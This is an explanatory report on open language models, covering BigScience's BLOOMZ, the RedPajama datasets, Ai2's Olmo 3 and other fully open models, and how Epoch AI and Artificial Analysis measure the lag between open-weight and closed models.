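**BLOOM had almost no post-training.** The original GPT-3 had none, so this too leaves the comparison between them unchanged. But by the time BLOOM caught up with GPT-3, two years after GPT-3's release, most of OpenAI's customers were using a better successor, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on example answers and on people's preferences between answers.

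### What BLOOMZ changed

BigScience had worked on post-training before BLOOM was ready. Participants in a series of hackathons wrote more than 2,000 prompts for about 170 existing English datasets. A prompt turns an item in a dataset, such as a film review marked "positive", into an instruction with a correct response. BigScience used some of these prompts to train a model called T0 and found that it could beat models ten times its size that lacked such training.

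The team then fine-tuned BLOOM in the same way to make BLOOMZ, extending the collection to 46 languages and 16 kinds of task, including translation. Fine-tuning used at most 13 billion tokens, under 4% of what pretraining had used, and the improvement levelled off after between 1 and 6 billion.

This post-training took few resources but had a large effect. With no examples in the prompt, BLOOM had scored close to chance on several tasks. In one of them, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets a third of the answers right. BLOOMZ did much better on these tasks, although none of them were in its post-training data. It was slightly worse at coding, solving 12.1% of problems at the first attempt compared with BLOOM's 15.5%.

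BLOOMZ was still far from a chatbot. Its training tasks were mostly academic exercises with short answers, and it had no training on human preferences. People in the open-source community knew this training was missing. In spring 2022, Louis Castricato of EleutherAI had started an offshoot, CarperAI, to make training on human feedback available to everyone. By the end of that year, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and had published software for the method, but OpenAI had already released ChatGPT in November.

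### RedPajama: rebuilding LLaMA's data

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The Chinchilla paper had recommended training models on more data for their size, and Meta went further than it recommended, training even the smallest model on a trillion tokens. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers but published neither the training data nor the code that prepared it. Small teams soon turned the weights into assistants such as Alpaca and Vicuna. RedPajama's organisers wanted to recreate what Meta had withheld.

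Together AI, a start-up that rents out computing power, led the RedPajama project. The project's partners included Stanford University, ETH Zurich, the Montreal research institute Mila and EleutherAI. Because a company led it, RedPajama is only partly a community project, although it depended on academic researchers and a public supercomputer.

Meta's paper described each of LLaMA's seven data sources in about a paragraph. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) list what they had to guess to reproduce the data. Meta had not specified which Common Crawl snapshots it used, so they used the first snapshot of each year from 2019 to 2023. Meta had also filtered web pages with a program that scored how closely they resembled pages cited by Wikipedia, but gave no details of it. The team trained its own version and adjusted the cut-off until the amount of text matched Meta's.

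The RedPajama-V1 dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens. Almost 90% is web text from Common Crawl, and the rest is code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. The dataset originally included Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that later featured in lawsuits against AI companies, but the team removed it.

To test the data, the team trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, called RedPajama-INCITE, on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Summit had over 27,000 chips, far more than BigScience had used, but they were V100s. Using them for this purpose was difficult in several ways:

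- The servers had IBM processors, for which nobody provided ready-made versions of current AI software. The team had to compile PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, from its source code.
- The V100s did not support bfloat16, so the team had to use float16, the format that BigScience blamed for its failed trial. It kept training stable by scaling numbers up and down to stay within range, and by lowering the learning rate.
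- The connections between servers were slow, and other projects needed the machine too. The larger model ran on 3,072 chips. Using more would have required more text per adjustment, which would have made the model learn less well.

The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, as many as the smallest LLaMA. It scored 43.1 on HELM, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA. MPT-7B, from the American start-up MosaicML, scored 44.4. Falcon-7B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built with state money, scored 44.1.

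On a second set of eight tests, the RedPajama model and LLaMA both averaged 68.8%. The tie is misleading, because LLaMA scored higher on six of the eight and one oddly low score pulled its average down.

The two models had the same size and the same number of training tokens, so a difference in training compute can't explain LLaMA's lead. Weber and colleagues suspect the number format, which forced them to use a lower learning rate, and the guesses they had made about the data. Their run differed from Meta's in both respects, so it can't show how much each contributed. Whether the few lost points came from the unsuitable machine, the incomplete recipe or both, more chips of the same kind would not have recovered them.

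The team also post-trained its model on collections of tasks, including the one from BigScience's hackathons. This version scored 49.2 on HELM, above LLaMA, but that doesn't show that the team had caught up with Meta. The LLaMA model in the comparison had no post-training, and HELM contains many tasks similar to those the RedPajama model was post-trained on. On the second set of tests, the post-training made no difference.

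The table puts the projects next to GPT-3, with compute calculated by the rule of thumb.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (closed, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | over 400 billion | over 20 | about 5 × 10^22 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
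| Pythia (largest) | 12 billion | 300 billion | 25 | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | about 140 | 4.2 × 10^22 |

The builders were using their compute better but did not have more of it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is over fifty times as much as BLOOM took and about 500 times as much as the larger RedPajama model.

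### From one recipe to raw material

The first RedPajama dataset imitated Meta's training data, but the second, RedPajama-V2, did not. It consists entirely of web text in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. It contains 113 billion documents and more than 100 trillion tokens, or about 30 trillion after removing the worst pages and exact duplicates.

Most datasets are already filtered, so users have to accept their makers' judgment of what text is good. Weber and colleagues left everything in and attached up to 46 measurements to the better documents, such as how repetitive a page is, how many of its lines end in punctuation, and how closely it resembles Wikipedia. Developers can then try different filters without processing the web data again.

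The RedPajama-V2 team trained small models on differently filtered versions of the dataset, and the choice of filter clearly affected the results. The best version did about as well as RefinedWeb, the web collection used to train Falcon, for a model with 468 million parameters, and slightly worse for one with 1.6 billion. RedPajama-V2 gave users a large amount of text in a convenient form, but they still had to find a filter that beat the best existing data. The team also did not thoroughly check the text for benchmark questions.

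### What later builders inherited

The datasets outlasted the models. Apple, Salesforce and the cloud company Snowflake all used RedPajama data to train language models, and other researchers removed duplicates from the first version to make a smaller collection called SlimPajama. Earlier, Meta had trained OPT partly on the Pile, and Microsoft and Nvidia had used it for a model with 530 billion parameters. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, also trained its closed model Jurassic-1 on the Pile but did not say so plainly. Biderman and colleagues found out by getting the model to reproduce passages from the dataset, and AI21 privately confirmed it. Open data helped closed competitors as well as other open projects, so publishing it did not necessarily narrow the gap.

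EleutherAI's testing software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, also spread widely. It runs many benchmarks on any model in the same way, which matters because the grading method can change scores a lot. When EleutherAI graded models on a multiple-choice test by the full text of the answer instead of its letter, scores rose about as much as they would if the model were 26 times larger. BigScience built its own evaluation on the Harness, the RedPajama team used it to compare its models with LLaMA, and it became the usual tool for measuring open models.

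Biderman met Hailey Schoelkopf and Lintang Sutawika through BigScience, and both later worked on Pythia. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Its current projects include the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text that succeeds the Pile.

The Allen Institute for AI, which had salaried researchers from the start, included RedPajama's scientific papers and Stack Exchange pages in Dolma, the dataset it used to train the first Olmo models.

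## Fully open models in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) followed the first Olmo models with OLMo 2, then Olmo 3 in November 2025 and Olmo 3.1 three weeks later. By then several other groups had also released language models with their weights, training data and code. The table lists the largest model in each of the main families. The token counts come from Ettinger and colleagues and from Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, and the compute estimates use the rule of thumb.

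| Model | Maker | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Marin | Stanford University | 32 billion | 6.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 | A university in Abu Dhabi | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
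| Olmicro | Ai2 | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10^22 |

All of these are community-built models except SmolLM3, which comes from a start-up.

### How Ai2 built Olmo 3

The pretraining text for Olmo 3 is weighted towards science, mathematics and code. Ai2 had collected 137 billion tokens of program code, and the final mix contains 409 billion, so the average file appears about three times. Mathematical web pages appear four or five times. The team also greatly raised the proportion of ordinary web pages that are about science and software. A one-billion-parameter model trained on these proportions did as well as or better than one trained on the natural proportions on 41 of 54 test tasks, and slightly worse on the other 13.

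The most unusual source is a collection of scientific PDFs. Ai2's crawler gathered 238 million of them, mainly from academic sites and paper repositories, without bypassing paywalls. Software called olmOCR turned the pages into plain text, and two small Google models helped Ai2 find and remove documents with private information, such as bank statements. About 108 million documents remained after filtering. Many are long, which made them useful for teaching the model to handle long inputs.

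Midtraining had a large effect for its size. On Ai2's suite of mathematics tests, the larger Olmo 3 model scored 48.4 after the main run, which used 5.5 trillion tokens, and 69.7 after midtraining on another 200 billion. Its coding score rose from 29.8 to 39.7. Some of the improvement probably came from lowering the learning rate, as developers usually do towards the end of training, but the data was also very different. Ai2 labels well over half of the midtraining text as synthetic, meaning software, usually a language model, wrote or reworked it. The midtraining data includes mathematics problems with solutions, tidied-up Python code, quiz questions based on Reddit threads, and examples of written-out reasoning.

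To choose these sources, the team trained a partly trained model further on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with the same model trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, it tested 25 datasets in 80 such trials and kept five. Because each trial took little compute, people could work on different skills in parallel.

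The team also ran full-length trials of the combined data, because improving one skill often weakens another. In one test, the smaller model scored 60.8 in mathematics when trained on a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning, compared with 57.3 on the final mix, but it scored almost eight points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science.

Some of the midtraining data closely resembles the benchmark questions. For one dataset, a language model wrote 100 variations on each of the 7,500 practice problems that come with the MATH benchmark. A short trial with this data raised the MATH score by 13 points. Training on practice problems is legitimate, but it makes a high MATH score weaker evidence of general mathematical ability.

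Ai2 did remove text that contained actual benchmark questions. It focused on midtraining and later stages because models memorise most near the end of training. It found complete test sets in popular public datasets, and removing them lowered some scores substantially and left others unchanged. All the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked, yet the model did better on GSM8K after Ai2 removed them. Marin's developers had reported the same effect and attributed it to the leaked questions having a different format from the test.

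Ai2 also ran midtraining twice on the larger model, with different random choices, and averaged the two sets of weights. The separate runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the averaged model scored the 69.7 reported above. The final phase of pretraining, which included long documents, then let Olmo 3 handle eight times as much input, but its mathematics score fell to 61.4. Ai2 had kept two thirds of the text in that phase short to limit such losses.

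Preference training on pairs of good and bad answers raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 72.9. Further training on the good answers alone lowered it to 64.5.

Ai2 needed better software for reinforcement learning. The model's attempts at a problem averaged more than 14,000 tokens, and generating them took about five times as much computing power as learning from them. Waiting for the longest attempt in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the chips' computing power. Ai2 changed the software to start a new attempt as soon as one finished and to update the weights while other attempts were still running. Together with smaller fixes, these changes more than tripled the speed.

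Olmo 3.1 Think came from running the same reinforcement learning for 2,300 steps instead of 750. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. The team stopped because it had no more computing power to spare, although performance had not levelled off.

### What $2.75 million paid for

About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Ai2 had set aside a cluster of 1,024 H100s for the project. Ettinger and colleagues assume a price of $2 per chip per hour:

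56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This covers the whole cluster for the whole period, although pretraining used only half the cluster at first. The additional training for Olmo 3.1 Think would have cost about another $0.2 million at the same price.

The estimate leaves out salaries and most of the research. The team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one. Testing alone took 10 to 20% of the compute used while developing the recipe for the small reasoning model. The $2.75 million is therefore roughly what the final model would cost someone who already knew how to make it. Ai2 has published the recipe, so another group could start from there.

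Ai2's software also used the chips efficiently. According to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, Ai2 calculated that its 7-billion-parameter base model needed 2.5 times fewer chip-hours per token than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This figure measures training speed, not how much the model learned from each token.

### Olmo 3.1 beside Qwen 3 32B

Qwen 3 32B, the obvious comparison, has the same number of parameters as the larger Olmo. Alibaba trained it on roughly six times as many tokens and published its weights but not its training data. The table shows some of the results Ettinger and colleagues report for the finished models, in per cent.

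| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Apertus Instruct 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 36.2 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 0.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 79.2 | 9.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 9.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 70.2 |
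| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 27.9 |

In the full comparison of 16 tests, Olmo does better on seven and Qwen on nine, and several of the differences are too small to matter. Olmo's average is slightly higher, at 75.9 to 75.1, but Qwen would lead by about a point without IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. Olmo scores 68.1 on IFBench and Qwen 37.3. Ai2 had trained Olmo on instructions drawn partly from a training set made for IFBench, so this result is weak evidence of how the two models compare in general.

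Qwen's clearest leads are in science questions, logic puzzles and programming. The smaller Olmo model also trails its Qwen counterparts on knowledge, which Ettinger and colleagues suspect is mainly because Alibaba trained those models on the outputs of its largest one. Alibaba's newer Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking, which is the same size as the larger Olmo model, beats it on 11 of the 16 tests.

Olmo 3.1 still came close to Qwen 3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens, and its predecessor, OLMo 2 32B, helps to show why. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* describes that model as similar in performance to Qwen 2.5 32B, an earlier Alibaba model, at a third of the training cost. But its finished version scored 49.2% on MATH and 0.9% on AIME 2025. Pretraining compute can't explain Olmo 3.1's much higher math scores, because OLMo 2 32B had the same number of parameters and at least as many training tokens. Better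 midtraining data accounts for some of the improvement, and post-training on long written-out reasoning probably accounts for most, since the two base models are much closer in mathematics than the finished ones.

The comparison of token counts makes Olmo look better than it should, though, because it excludes training that other companies paid for. Ai2 used models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI to write much of the midtraining text and most of the post-training answers.

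### K2-V2, Apertus and Marin

K2-V2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) comes from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which released the weights, the complete training data and the training history. *K2-V2* (2025) calls it the strongest fully open model, and Ettinger and colleagues make the same claim for Olmo 3.

Both claims have some support. On Ai2's tests of base models, a K2-V2 version from January 2026 scores 72.9 in mathematics and Olmo 3 scores 61.9, while Olmo is slightly ahead in coding. Among the finished models, Olmo leads in mathematics and programming, and K2-V2 leads on MMLU and GPQA. K2-V2 might do better with more elaborate fine-tuning or a higher limit on answer length. Its developers used only a simple form of supervised fine-tuning, and they let it write up to 128,000 tokens per answer, four times the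 limit in Ai2's tests. But K2-V2 has more than twice as many parameters and took almost six times as much compute to train, so Olmo performs better for the resources it used.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) presents open models designed to work in many languages and comply with the rules on training data. The team comes mainly from the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and from CSCS, the Swiss supercomputing centre. The models come in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

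The larger Apertus model has the same number of parameters and training tokens as K2-V2, but its base model scores 39.7 in mathematics and 23.3 in coding, compared with 72.9 and 38.4 for K2-V2. Training compute can't explain this gap, much of which appeared late in training. K2-V2's mathematics score rose from 46.1 to 72.8 over its last 2.7 trillion tokens, after its developers had added material for reasoning, while Apertus's rose only from 34.2 to 40.6 over its last 3 trillion.

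Apertus Instruct is also not a reasoning model, which puts it at a large disadvantage on competition mathematics. It did better on PopQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 33.6%, ahead of both Olmo 3.1 Think and Qwen 3 32B. These tests are almost entirely in English, so much of what the Swiss team was trying to achieve is not measured.

Marin is closest to Olmo 3 in size and compute. Its mathematics score almost doubled, from 25.8 to 49.3, during the last phase of training, when the Stanford team lowered the learning rate. The finished base model is about 13 points behind Olmo 3 in mathematics and nine behind in coding, but roughly level on multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. Unlike Olmo 3, it had not had a long-document training phase when Ai2 tested it. Stanford also trained an 8-billion-parameter Marin on 12.7 trillion tokens, more than Ai2 used for either Olmo 3 model.

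### Small models for research

SmolLM3 and Olmicro are small enough for people with modest hardware to use. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens, an unusually large number for a model with 3 billion parameters. It then post-trained the model on example answers and preferences, without reinforcement learning.

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia, the suite that EleutherAI built for studying how models learn. Researchers still use Pythia, but its largest model does no better than chance on MMLU. Olmicro's five base models have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and all went through the same three stages of training. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such servers.

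Olmicro has a hybrid design. In a standard language model, every layer can access each earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the input. In Olmicro, 80% of the layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, which saves memory on long inputs. All five models can handle up to 64,000 tokens.

The largest Olmicro averages 56.5 on Ai2's base-model tests, close to the 56.7 of SmolLM3, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and it predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. If small models' scores can predict those of larger models this well, researchers can test ideas with less compute, although Ai2 checked this only over a narrow range of sizes.

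Ai2 published the data and code for Olmicro, along with 1,707 copies of the models saved during training. Researchers can use these copies to find out when a skill appears, or restart training from any of them with different data.

### What open training data makes possible

Some research, including some work on reinforcement learning, requires a model's training data as well as its finished weights. Many researchers have tested new reinforcement learning methods on open-weight models whose pretraining data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which random or otherwise meaningless rewards improved such a model's scores as much as correct ones did. A likely reason is that the model had already seen the test questions during training, so almost any further training brought out the answers. To rule this out, Ai2 released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a version for such experiments, and removed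 from its practice problems anything that also appears in the earlier training text.

People can also trace an answer to its possible sources. Ai2 (2025) added a tool called OlmoTrace to its public demo in April 2025. While the user waits, it searches trillions of tokens of training text and shows documents that contain the same wording as the answer. A match proves that the model was trained on those words, but not that the matching document led to the answer. Only the maker of a closed model could build the same tool for it.

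Saved copies from different stages of training help researchers find out which step made a model behave as it does, something they can't tell from the finished model alone. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, used Olmo models of up to 32 billion parameters, saved before post-training and after each step of it.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares the smaller Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid, a model of the same size whose design Olmicro builds on. The study measured how well each model predicted six kinds of text at 30 matched points in training. The hybrid's advantage was larger on a selected set of tokens than on all tokens, for every kind of text and at all 30 points. The researchers chose the token selection method by looking at the final pair of checkpoints, so they treat the earlier pairs as a check on the result and not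 as an independent replication.

Ai2 says independent researchers have used its releases to study unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of reasoning and the reuse of human-written text.

### Smaller than the leaders, and less tested as agents

The largest models in these families have 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has 40 times as many, though it may use only some of them for each token. Even so, Olmo's results against Qwen 3 32B show only that a nonprofit can compete with companies at a size far smaller than the companies' largest models.

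Agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps, are another weak point. On BFCL, which tests whether a model picks the right software function and gives it the right inputs, Olmo 3.1 Instruct scores 58.8%, while Qwen 3 32B, with its reasoning switched off, scores 63.1%. When the models can search the web to answer factual questions, Qwen leads by two points.

Olmo outscores Qwen 55.6% to 46.7% on LitQA2, a set of questions about scientific papers. But the test has only 75 questions, and Ai2 had trained Olmo on examples that use the same paper-search tool.

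None of these tests is long. The two search tests allow at most ten turns, while many agents now work on a software project for hours. Ai2's training examples for tool use were also mostly short. They included 200,000 simulated examples, in which fewer than a quarter of the requests needed several steps. Fewer than 30,000 examples used real search tools.

Ai2 has since built more specialised agents. MolmoWeb, released in spring 2026, operates a web browser by looking at screenshots. The Decoder reports that the 8-billion-parameter version completed 78.2% of the tasks on WebVoyager, a test covering 15 popular sites, and beat Fara-7B, the previous open leader. It completed 35.3% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, another browsing test.

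### What Ai2 has released since Olmo 3.1

In June 2026, a dispute arose over whether Ai2 would keep training large Olmo models from scratch. Ai2 had the means to do at least some large-scale work. Its *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that new Nvidia machines had begun operating under a $152 million programme funded by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation.

Most of Ai2's language releases in 2026 have been small models or agents. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* lists the SERA coding agents in February and Olmo Hybrid in March. Ai2 says Olmo Hybrid learns as much as a standard model from half the data. After June, Ai2 released Olmicro, the first of four releases planned for one week. The next day it released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* says was trained entirely in simulated search environments.

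Olmicro shows that Ai2 still trains language models from scratch, but the largest Olmicro model is about a twelfth the size of Olmo 3, so it doesn't settle the dispute about large models. When Olmo 3 came out, Olmo team member Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that it was crucial for fully open models to compete on performance, not just replicate models from six to twelve months earlier. Olmicro is useful for research, but a model that small was never meant to compete on performance.

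## What the capability gap is, and how large it is

Olmo 3.1 came close to a company's model of the same size, but it is much further behind the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached. There are two ways to measure the distance on a given date. The time lag is how long ago closed models first reached an open model's current level. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open one.

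The two can move in opposite directions. The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. For simplicity, suppose the models in the table were the only ones.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap | First closed model at the open model's level | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 6.0 points | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 days |
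| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 points | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 156 days |

Over these three months, the time lag fell by 17 days while the score gap grew by almost two points. The score gap is the progress closed models made during the time lag. They gained about four points in the 173 days after GPT-5 came out, and about six in the 156 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

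If closed models improved at a constant rate, the two measures would carry the same information:

score gap = rate of improvement × time lag

But the frontier's rate of improvement has changed. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A four-month lag equals two points at the slower rate and almost five at the faster one, so open models can stay the same number of months behind while the score gap grows. The time lag matters more to someone who wants to know when a capability will become downloadable, while the score gap matters more to a customer choosing a model today.

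### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

No single benchmark works for long. Very weak models all score close to 0% on a hard test, and very strong ones all score close to 100% on an easy test, so each test can only separate models that are somewhere in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, joins many tests together by giving every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

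expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks and so link them.

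The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that still holds, an 8-point gap means the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

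### The daily comparison and the 5% rule

For its latest estimate, Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and did the following:

1. It picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available on that day.
2. It looked back through the closed and open models that had held the overall record, and found the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
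3. It counted the days since then, which gave the time lag for that day.
4. It averaged the lags over the whole period.

Every ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI uses repeated sampling to test whether one model is "significantly better" than another. It draws a random sample from its collection of benchmark scores, putting each score back after drawing it, so some scores appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the index to this sample. Epoch AI repeats this process many times and checks how often the open model beats the earlier record holder. If the open model wins in at least 5% of the refitted indices, it counts as having caught up.

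This rule is generous. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Among the models in Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level 153 days earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December with 154.2, and no stronger model took the lead until 5 February. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in just 5% of the resampled indices, the record holder would count as "not significantly better" until 4 February, and the lag would be 75 days instead of 153. The rule also favours open models with few test results, because their wide range of plausible scores makes it easier for them to count as having caught up.

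Epoch AI's average lag for January to May 2026 is four months under the 5% rule, or six months if the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's. The average score gap is 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Closed models gain 14 points a year, so they take about seven months to gain 8, which is closer to the six-month lag than to the four-month one.

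Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was an average lag of three months, or 3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. There is only weak evidence that the lag has since grown from three months to four, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method changed. The earlier calculation averaged the time open models took to reach each capability level, while the newer one averages the lag over days.

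The gap varies widely around these averages. In summer 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. This figure is easy to confuse with the gap between open and closed models, but it compares countries. It includes closed Chinese models and groups American open-weight models, such as Llama, with American closed ones.

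### The Artificial Analysis indices

Artificial Analysis, which also produces the openness index, runs its own tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In three of the four most heavily weighted evaluations, the model works as an agent. In AA-Briefcase, for example, it has up to 500 turns to complete each task, and the tasks come from business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files.

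Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests in its Intelligence Index that have become too easy, and the index went through nine versions in 2026 alone. A model's score can therefore fall even though the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon 375B, a model from the makers of K2-V2, a score of 31 under an earlier version and 18 under the current one. Scores from different months are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index.

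Artificial Analysis has a second measure, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, which also underlies the ECI. School examiners use this branch of statistics to compare pupils who sat different exams.

Raschka used the Progress Index for his December 2026 count. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a public closed model first matched or exceeded its score to when the open weights became public. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

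The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by one day every day until a better open model replaces Kimi. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than the average lag a user experiences, which is one reason Raschka's release figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's daily averages. The lag at release also depends on which date counts as the release. People could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API on 23 October, and counting from then would cut the 64 days by at least 12.

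Scores on the Progress Index also change slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 341 in November, four points above the score Raschka used. A change that small usually makes no difference, but it can shift the lag by months when a model only just matches an earlier one.

A third estimate, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), scores all models on the same version of the Intelligence Index. It covers 324 open-weight models as of June 2026 and keeps the 23 that beat every earlier open model. The lag behind closed models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was smallest, at 2.2 months, with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the leading open model in June and matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. It scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude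 Fable 5, scored 60. The gap was nine points despite the short lag because closed models had just made a big jump.

DeepSeek V3's estimated lag depends greatly on the index used. On the Intelligence Index, it matched Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, which gives the lag of 9.8 months. But Epoch AI's October 2025 table puts DeepSeek V3 at 132.3 and Claude 3 Opus at 126.8. On that scale, the first closed model to beat DeepSeek V3 was o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, which reduces the lag to 105 days, or about three and a half months.

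The longer figure is probably an overestimate. yaroslavvb used a version of the Intelligence Index whose tests were chosen for 2026 models. Older models score low on these tests, so small differences in score determine which closed model counts as their equal. yaroslavvb acknowledges this problem for 2023 models, and it may well affect 2024 models too. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a short post comparing the two approaches, also found that the ECI curve diverged from the Intelligence Index curve, especially for the most recent models.

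### Public tests and private tests

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise on similar ones. Private benchmarks, whose questions only the testers have, are much harder to prepare for. A study posted on the forum LessWrong found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones.

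Epoch AI sees the same pattern and suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. A little-known company that publishes its weights has a motive to do this because it depends on benchmark tables to get noticed, while OpenAI already has customers. But many private tests are also newer than public ones and involve longer, less familiar tasks, so a model may do badly on them because it is weaker at those tasks, not because it was tuned to the public tests. The difference of about four months is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of tuning.

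The Artificial Analysis index includes both public and private tests. Its office-automation test uses 657 tasks that the benchmark's developers kept private, while its test on long PDF documents is public. A lag measured with this index should therefore be less sensitive to tuning than one measured only with public tests, though tuning can still affect it.

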